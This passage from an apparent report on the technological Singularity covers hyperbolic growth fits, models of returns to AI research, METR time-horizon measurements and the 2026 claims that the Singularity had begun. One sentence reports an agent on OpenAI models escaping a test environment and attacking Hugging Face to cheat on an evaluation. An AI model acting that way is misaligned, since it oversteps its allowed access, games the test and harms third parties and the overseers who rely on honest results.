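where T is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030, the τ² hardly matters and the formula is the old hyperbola. Close to 2030 it keeps the denominator above zero, and the singularity becomes a peak of 8.23 billion people. The formula is symmetrical, so population in 2062 would be back at its level of 1998.

Yakovenko chose this way of rounding off the curve after the slowdown had become visible, so the good fit after 2000 is not a successful prediction. The formula also puts the peak in 2030 whatever value τ has. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had rounded off the same hyperbola differently, and in his version population levels off without a peak. United Nations demographers, who project births and deaths by age, expect the peak in the mid-2080s. World population stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and was growing by about 70 million a year. At that pace, by the end of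 2025 it would have passed the maximum that Yakovenko forecast for 2030.

The dates from all these fits are far apart:

| Source | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson, the curve he rejected | World output to 2000 | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, final result | Population, output and share prices | 2042–2062 |
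| Roodman | World output to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman | World output to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman | Population to 2019 | 2175 |
| Yakovenko, slower curve | Population to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, faster curve | Population from 1700 to 2000 | 2030, avoided |

### How much can the record support?

Critics often object that nobody knows how large the ancient economy was. One set of population estimates has a margin of error of 100 percent for 10,000 BCE and 75 percent for the year 1. Estimates agree partly because historians have copied and adjusted each other's figures. The data on output are poorer still. For the period before 1500, Roodman had figures for income per person only for the years 1 and 1000, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His output series is therefore not independent evidence that the economy followed the same pattern as population.

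These errors have little effect on the date. The median date moved from 2047 to 2050 when Roodman lowered the older figures, with larger cuts the further back they went, and to 2043 when he raised them. When the curve reaches infinity depends mostly on recent growth, for which the data are good.

Poor data matter more for deciding whether growth sped up steadily through a feedback loop or jumped a few times for separate reasons. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than by equal percentages. In his account, the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between such jumps, the percentage growth rate slowly falls, whereas in hyperbolic growth it rises. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern of equal gains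 across countries and periods, and professional forecasts fitted it too. Another jump is possible, but the past jumps don't show when it would happen.

Researchers also have only one world history to learn from. The thousands of simulated histories show how much luck could matter if the model is right, but they add no evidence that it is right. Separate continents could provide independent tests, but Roodman judged the data for the Americas before 1492 too sparse and uncertain to model. Kremer's five regions are still the closest thing to a repeated experiment.

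The strongest evidence against continued acceleration comes from the countries with the most advanced technology. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. World growth sped up in the twentieth century partly because poorer countries were catching up, which they cannot do for ever. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) surveyed existing forecasts and found general agreement that growth in world output per person will continue to slow.

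However, economists find this steadiness hard to explain. In most models where output pays for more workers, machines and research, and these in turn raise output, output either explodes or shrinks. It grows at a constant rate only if some quantity has exactly the right value. Textbook models avoid the problem by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate. Two centuries of steady growth are therefore a weak guarantee that the rate will stay the same, because nobody has a well-supported theory of why it should.

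The leading explanation of economic growth also gives no reason to expect it to accelerate. According to this explanation, new ideas become harder to find, and growth stays steady only because the number of researchers keeps rising. As population growth slows, the number of researchers should grow more slowly, and so should the economy.

### Could AI restart the loop?

Tom Davidson examined this possibility in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times its present rate, at some point before 2100. He agreed that curves such as Roodman's should not be extended past 1880 by default, because they assume that more output leads to more people. But if AI systems could replace people in both production and research, companies could use output to build more AI systems. Those systems would produce more ideas, which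 would increase output further.

An example from Roodman shows why it matters which inputs can grow. Suppose that labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 and produce an output of 1 in a generation. Each input then grows by the amount of output:

- If labour, capital and skills grow but technology does not, they double to 2 and output doubles to 2. In the next generation they reach 4, and output doubles again. Growth is exponential.
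- If technology grows too, output after one generation is 2 × 2 = 4, because twice the resources are used twice as well. Each input then gains another 4 and reaches 6, so output is 6 × 6 = 36. It first grew fourfold, then ninefold.
- If labour cannot grow, extra machines eventually have nobody to operate them, and the acceleration can disappear.

Since 1880 the richest economies have been closest to the third case, and AI that could replace workers would move them towards the second. Davidson found that with such AI, a wide range of standard growth models, including some designed to explain steady growth, produce explosive growth for plausible parameter values. Many do so even if new ideas keep getting harder to find, because the number of AI researchers can grow faster and faster.

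The conclusion depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people. In one of the models Davidson reviewed, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and lasting acceleration requires continually automating new tasks. A few essential tasks that still need people can hold back everything else. If an AI system wrote software very well but could not build a factory or run a clinical trial, much of the feedback loop would still depend on people. The historical curves contain no information about this, because nothing in the past 12,000 years could substitute for people in most of their work.

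Davidson also considered the objection that 30 percent growth is far above anything the world economy has achieved. He replied that the 3 percent growth of 1900 would have looked just as implausible in 1400, when growth was about 0.3 percent. This is a fair answer to the claim that a lack of precedent alone rules out such growth, but a past tenfold increase is not evidence that another is likely.

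In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth figures for the twentieth century only and had not mentioned advanced AI, so the experts may have assumed that nothing would replace human labour. Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible this century. Later results from Jones, López-Salido and Philippon strengthen the case that growth will not accelerate while people do the research, but they cannot settle what would happen if AI did it.

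### What a date of infinity predicts

A fitted curve of this kind can be tested long before its final date. The smooth version of Roodman's curve ends in 2047, but it has world output growing by about 6 percent in 2019, 8.5 percent in 2026 and 30 percent in 2041. Economists can compare these rates with published statistics each year. Demographers likewise rejected the doomsday equation before its final date of November 2026.

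The predicted date is mostly a restatement of the current growth rate. Without shocks or depreciation, the time left until infinity is 1/(B × growth rate). With B at 0.55 and growth at 3 percent, this is about 61 years. As long as growth stays at 3 percent, the answer remains 61 years, so the calculation can predict a singularity even for an economy whose growth never accelerates. For population, where B is close to 1, growth has fallen below 1 percent a year, so the same calculation now puts infinity more than a century away.

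The equations also contain no measure of intelligence. Von Foerster's equation would have been correct if the world had filled up with people of ordinary intelligence. The connection with a technological Singularity comes from a separate argument, which Roodman and Davidson both make, that AI is the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

A curve fitted to past growth also cannot show how the growth will end. Roodman simulated an economy that stagnates for centuries and then shoots towards infinity. He then added natural resources that production uses up and that recover slowly. The new economy took off about a thousand years earlier, but it soon exhausted its resources and output fell to almost nothing. Someone who saw only the rise in output could not have told the two economies apart.

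## What turns a hope about the Singularity into a testable hypothesis?

A hope about the Singularity becomes testable when its author states what to measure, what level it must reach and by when, what would drive the change, and which result would count against the hypothesis. Few statements about the Singularity meet all these conditions. The growth equations that economists now apply to AI research come closest, because they reduce much of the argument over an intelligence explosion to a number that researchers can try to estimate.

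### How an "if" disappears

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described how writers avoid this work. They begin with "if this technology were possible" and go on to consequences that demand attention now. Along the way they drop the "if", and readers end up preparing for something that may never happen. In one of his examples, if people could abolish ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some advocates drop the condition and claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely it is to succeed.

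Nordmann objected that ethical attention is scarce and that imagined futures draw it away from technologies already changing people's lives. He thought the public had handled global warming better, because people first asked whether the trend was real and then how to stop it.

Nordmann also distrusted exponential curves, which can make a small result look like the start of a huge one. According to the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" is ambiguous. If the speed grows twentyfold every four years, it reaches that of speech by about 2013 (counting speech as 150 five-letter words a minute, at 8 bits a letter). If it rises by the same 9.5 bits every year, patients in 2020 can spell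 about 22 letters a minute. Nordmann's deeper objection was that selecting letters by concentrating may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts at all.

Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. Unlikely outcomes can deserve thought if they are bad enough. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths has the same expected death toll as the certainty of ten thousand.

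The history of AI since then favours Roache. Bostrom had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out, and Nordmann complained that this shifted the burden of proof to the doubters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, so the people who had considered the possibility early had not wasted their time. But Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out doesn't show how likely it is. Roache's argument requires at least a rough probability, and nobody can estimate one for a claim with no definite content. The philosopher Armin Grunwald took a middle position, that speculation has a place in thinking about technology as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge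 supports it.

### Extracting a claim that can fail

Acceleration and a break in history, which accounts of the Singularity tend to share, are too vague to test on their own. A testable hypothesis needs something more specific:

- **A defined quantity.** "Progress" has no unit, but the computing power needed to reach a given score on a fixed test does.
- **A threshold.** Without one, believers can count any increase as a success.
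- **A date or a rate.** A rate is often more useful, because people can check it long before the final date.
- **A mechanism.** A bare forecast can fail without one, but a mechanism also predicts what should happen first.
- **A result that would count against the claim.** The author has to name it in advance, or every failure can become a delay.

Many claims lack some of these but still have a core that people can check. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) proposes a method for finding it. The first step is to restate the claim as something people could observe, without strengthening or weakening it to suit one side. The second is to look for hidden assumptions until both sides agree on what they are arguing about. Three sentences show how much the results can differ.

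Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 already specifies an event and a date. It needs only rules for the test, which his bet with Kapor supplies. But the prediction includes no mechanism, so we would learn very little about an intelligence explosion if it failed.

The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" and would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". The computer scientist Toby Walsh quotes this statement in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). The word "could" makes the first claim compatible with any outcome. The second claim is partly testable, because it implies that once AI systems redesign themselves without human help, the time between improvements of equal size should shrink. If that time grew over several generations, Hawking would have been wrong.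 Testers would still have to agree on how to measure an improvement and what counts as help.

The prediction that technology will let people transcend human nature cannot fail. Nordmann quotes the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who described agriculture, plumbing and clothes as attempts to do that. If plumbing counts, the prediction came true thousands of years ago, and otherwise believers can wait forever. A critic who added a measure and a date would be testing a claim that the believer never made.

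Armstrong and Sotala accepted that authors may disown the predictions extracted from their work. They extracted one from John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which holds that running a program is not enough to produce a conscious mind. Perfectly human behaviour by a computer would not refute the argument, but people who believe it should expect a project based on modified human brains to produce something that seems conscious sooner than one based on algorithms. Language models, which are algorithms, now discuss consciousness fluently, and nobody has built the brain-based alternative. This is some evidence against the extracted prediction, but not against Searle's conclusion.

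### The weak step in the argument for an explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument, that machines able to design better machines would start an explosion, in three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, within centuries.
2. If so, AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades.
3. If so, superintelligence will follow within decades. It would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

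Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers limited this exception to things that stop intelligent systems from using abilities they have, so it can't excuse every failure. If AI systems worked hard on their successors under good conditions and made no progress, the third premise would be false. The first premise is harder to check because it allows centuries. Chalmers's own forecast was more specific. He would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

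He considered the most crucial assumption to be the proportionality thesis, which lies behind the third premise. It is the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th step. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain over infinitely many generations is only about 21 percent.

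Walsh made the same objection with larger steps. If the first improvement adds half the original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the system improves forever but never reaches twice its original intelligence. He thought most AI systems had followed this pattern, with easy gains at first and great difficulty afterwards. Chalmers's partial defence was that the thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. Neither could show by reasoning alone which pattern AI would follow.

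Walsh also distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at learning tasks. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped them improve their own learning algorithms, and human researchers still had to do that work. This is out of date, since AI systems now do part of this research. The point about diminishing returns still holds, because AI can contribute to research while each advance becomes harder than the last. Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, so he would be refuted by runaway improvement after it arrives, rather than by its arrival.

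The word "intelligence" is a problem for both believers in the Singularity and skeptics. Walsh pointed out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need the word. It needs one ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Scientific ability might rise with programming ability. It is much less clear that happiness would, so an explosion in programming ability might not bring the life that many people hope for from the Singularity.

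### Watching an explosion from inside and outside

Hutter asked who would be able to observe an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of artificial minds in a simulated world, running on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, they notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside can record events and replay them in slow motion, but eventually their equipment falls behind. What they see may also start to look like noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Outsiders would then see an explosion of speed, but might not be able to tell that intelligence was involved.

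Intelligence might also have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can improve on perfect play. Hutter used chess to show how a choice of scale can hide such a limit. Suppose that perfect play scores 1 and a program's score I rises steadily from 0 to 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100 and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The rescaled score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play, even though its last improvements make almost no difference to its games.

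Researchers therefore have to fix the scale before looking at the results, and begin while people can still judge the work. The difficulties Hutter describes are greatest at the end of an intelligence explosion, when outsiders no longer understand what is happening. At the beginning, people can measure how long it takes to double the efficiency of software on a fixed set of tasks.

### The simplest model

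The standard growth model starts from that kind of measurement. Let A be the level of AI software and R the amount of research. In suitable units,

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Suppose that AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

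Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that no work is duplicated (λ = 1).

| | β = 0.5, r = 2 | β = 1, r = 1 | β = 1.5, r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
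| Ten doublings together | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |
| All doublings together | 41 months | No limit | No limit |

In the first column, software becomes a thousand times better in 40 months, and the formula reaches infinity a month later. In the last column, every doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before, so progress continues but full automation of research does not produce an explosion.

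The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how fast. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is again 2, but the doublings shrink more slowly and add up to about 75 months. Predicting a date therefore requires both exponents and the length of the first doubling.

In the model, if AI has taken over the research and each doubling still takes longer than the last on the same chips, r is below 1, which would count against an explosion. The chips have to stay the same because a company that buys more of them could shorten its doubling times even if r were below 1.

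### What is r?

Researchers cannot yet run this test because people still do part of the work. Instead, they estimate r from history by comparing how often software efficiency doubled with how often accumulated research effort doubled. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, studies software because it is close to the research that AI systems would do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth. It called the evidence inconclusive but recommended preparing for the possibility.

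Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates of r in November 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the central values for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

These estimates are shaky. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill argued that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Researchers have had to use rough substitutes for research effort, such as the number of published papers on language processing, which misses ideas from other fields of AI. If true effort grew faster than the paper count, r is lower than estimated.

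The simple model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pointed out that enough first-year students could then do better AI research than one of the field's best scientists. His own model separates efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, millions of AI workers wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to each kind of progress to exceed 1.

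| Returns on | Best estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

An explosion followed in 49 percent of simulations that drew values from these uncertainties. The result depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress: none of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by about a factor of ten, so the next step is to measure it better, which could change the estimated probability a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a similar list of things to measure for research in general: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks.

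### Is computing power a bottleneck?

AI research uses computers to test ideas as well as to run automated researchers. If every test needs a large share of a company's chips, a million extra researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips. Tadepalli's model leaves out this problem.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace computing power with researchers' thinking. In their main model the two were strong substitutes, so more thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI systems, the elasticity was close to zero, so more thinking would achieve very little without more chips. The two models give opposite results from limited data, and which one is right depends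 on whether useful experiments have to be large.

Chan and colleagues found arguments on both sides. Small experiments may not show what works in the largest systems, but researchers already sometimes extrapolate successfully from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that some earlier studies underestimated software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. But it also reports that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that work best at large scale, which makes computing power look more like a bottleneck.

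*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models an intermediate case. It divides research into thinking and physical inputs, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed and thinking grows with A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.7λ − β). Growth then accelerates only if the ordinary r exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. That threshold falls inside the range Ho and Whitfill found, so whether an explosion occurs depends on where in that range r lies. An r of 1.9 would still produce one, but an r of 1.2 would not.

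The elasticity might also fall as AI companies grow, in which case an explosion could start and then fizzle out. Training time is another constraint, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but they found no direct evidence of how far this could go.

### Looking for a singularity in the economy

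The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for warning signs in economic statistics. He defined an economic singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 percent a year. Faster computers alone won't produce this, because people still need food, and factories still need materials and workers. Growth that fast depends on whether cheap information can replace these things.

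Suppose computing becomes 10 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, people increase their use of it so much that its share of spending rises by about 2.5 percent a year, for example from 2.0 to 2.6 percent over a decade. Overall growth speeds up because the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up more of the total. If the elasticity is below 1, the share shrinks, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference to growth.

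Nordhaus simulated production in an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth rose slowly for decades, then soared after about 70 years. He derived from this model six signs that should appear before a Singularity, added a seventh test based on what consumers buy, and checked each against American data.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
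|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | On the whole the reverse, with a tiny effect on growth | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
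| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5 percent in the 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The amount of capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a growing share of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012 | Positive |
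| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative. Even if the two positive trends continued, they would take about a century or more to reach the level at which growth takes off in Nordhaus's simulation. He concluded that the Singularity was not near.

Technologists in Silicon Valley objected that official statistics miss the value of free digital services. Nordhaus answered that the two positive tests hardly depend on such measurements. He also estimated that personal use of the internet was worth about $135 billion a year in unmeasured benefits, which would add 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. But his stated assumptions, that 245 million adults each spend half an hour a day online at a net value of $9 an hour, give about $400 billion. Even that larger figure would add only about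 0.1 points a year, far too little to turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

The projections of a century are the least reliable part. Nordhaus called such projections primitive, and a straight line gives too late a date for a process that speeds up. He also set no minimum size for a positive result, so a small rise in capital's share counts as one even if expensive housing caused it. The tests also apply to only one route to a singularity. In his model, wages rise faster and faster because the few tasks left to people become extremely valuable. Stagnant wages are therefore evidence against this model, but not against an explosion in which machines replace workers completely.

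Economic statistics are also likely to show an intelligence explosion late. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly inside a few companies, software efficiency would change first, and national productivity would change only after other businesses started using the new systems. Nordhaus's negative results from 2015 are good evidence that the American economy was not then approaching a singularity of the kind he modelled, but much weaker evidence about r, which none of his tests measured.

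## Do current measurements show that a singularity has begun?

By December 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and one leading company was improving its systems about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. But an intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to shorten the wait for the next one. Nobody had shown that this was happening, and most of the people who announced the Singularity in 2026 were making a weaker claim. AI can become very capable through steady progress, and progress can speed up simply because companies spend more.

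### What the declarations meant

Elon Musk made the first declaration in January, as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. He said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", and LaPresse (2026) reports that he compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. In late July he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things". This is a much weaker claim, because a machine can be superhuman at particular tasks, as pocket calculators are at arithmetic, without surpassing human intelligence in general. Electrek (2026) notes that Musk had predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

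Altman said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". That month, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson replied that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The agent was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) also concludes that we are not, because AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter.

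These replies assume a stronger sense of "singularity" than Altman's. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" described a gradual transformation in which one new capability after another becomes routine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that the essay never defines the term. Without a definition, any new capability can count as evidence for Altman's claim.

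In August the founders of the payments company Stripe wrote to their investors that they had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). They explained that they had seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies. They also called the term fuzzy and distanced themselves from millenarian forecasts. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes them as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", but the letter describes a working assumption.

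Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the Singularity had begun that year. Clark (2026) defines it in *Import AI 477* as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge's passage begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress. AI that falls short of people in many ways could still speed up science enough to meet Clark's definition without meeting Vinge's condition.

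Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. Semafor reports that he closed a Google event in May by saying "we're at the foothills of the singularity". At Stanford the same week, he said more fully that people may realise in ten years that they were in the foothills when he spoke. In the transcript published by McDowell (2026), he uses "singularity" for the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, his term for human-level AI, which he expects in about 2030, plus or minus a year.

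Each statement can be turned into a claim that could be proved wrong. Only Hassabis gave a date for his, so the other deadlines in the table were added here.

| Speaker | Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI has surpassed human intelligence and is accelerating | At the end of 2026, skilled people still do better on a broad, fixed set of intellectual tasks |
| Altman | A gradual transformation is under way | AI's abilities and its use at work stop growing by the end of 2027 |
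| Stripe | Business trends changed in January 2026 | Company formation is back on its old trend by the end of 2027 |
| Clark | AI is speeding up science as a whole | By 2030, discoveries per year have risen only in mathematics and computing |
| Hassabis | Human-level AI will arrive in about 2030 | It has not arrived by the end of 2031 |

Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is machines a billion times as powerful as all human brains. None of the five statements requires anything close to that, and only Musk's requires superhuman intelligence to exist already.

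### How long a task can AI finish?

The most widely quoted measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI. It then fits a curve to the results to find each system's time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours in February 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series for METR with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's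 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The doubling time used to be longer, at about seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at that rate, compared with tenfold when the doubling time is 3.6 months. The hyperbolic models predict shrinking doubling times, so this is the public measurement that looks most like the start of an explosion.

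But the measurement is imprecise for long tasks. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the system solved some of the hardest tasks and left few failures to estimate its limit from. In the version of the test METR used in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The scale can also mislead, like Hutter's rescaled chess scores. If a system could do tasks of every length at least half the time, its time horizon would be infinite, even if it were only slightly better than the previous system.

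The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that a computer can score all of them, none involves other people or other AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human testers small and biased.

Data from inside the AI companies suggest that AI can reliably complete only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports the length of real research task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times skilled programmers in general, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold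 difference applies, a factor of three or four remains, which the messiness of real work could explain.

OpenAI's agents are still improving quickly on such tasks. *Research acceleration*, from OpenAI, reports that between March and October their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the March and October tasks are comparable, the length of task the agents can handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. They may not be comparable, because researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them.

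Systems do worst where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). If Musk's claim covers intellectual work in general, this evidence contradicts it.

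### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The mathematical results are hard to dismiss as unrealistic tests. In October OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach at first, and Claude went well beyond him towards the end. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic soon used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

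The AI could not have memorised the answers, because there were none to memorise. These results therefore show very high capability in at least one field. However, mathematics suits AI unusually well, because developers train systems by rewarding correct results and a computer can check a proof at once. If an AI proposes a drug, a clinical trial may take years to show whether it works.

This limits how far the results support Clark. Besides mathematics, he cited AI-designed viruses, drugs in trials and laboratory robots. These are examples of what AI can do, but he gave no figures for whether biology or materials science is moving faster. His test has clearly been met only in mathematics, where people are already struggling to keep up. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through OpenAI's papers. But a proof about prime numbers does not make the next AI system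 easier to build, so the relevant field for self-accelerating progress is AI research.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic reported that its models wrote 80 percent of its new code in May 2026, according to the newsletter Telling the Future. Clark said that by October the company's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. Neither figure measures how fast research is going. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI reduces that time to zero, research becomes at most twice as fast, however much code the AI can write.

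Use of AI at OpenAI has also grown quickly. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that each researcher's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, up from 0.5. OpenAI's staff nevertheless credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, although one specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. They also thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas are worth testing.

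METR has also tested how well AI agents do research alone. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1 percent improvement cost roughly $2,500 in labour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and two older models achieved none. Above a budget of about $3,300, even the best model was worse value than people.

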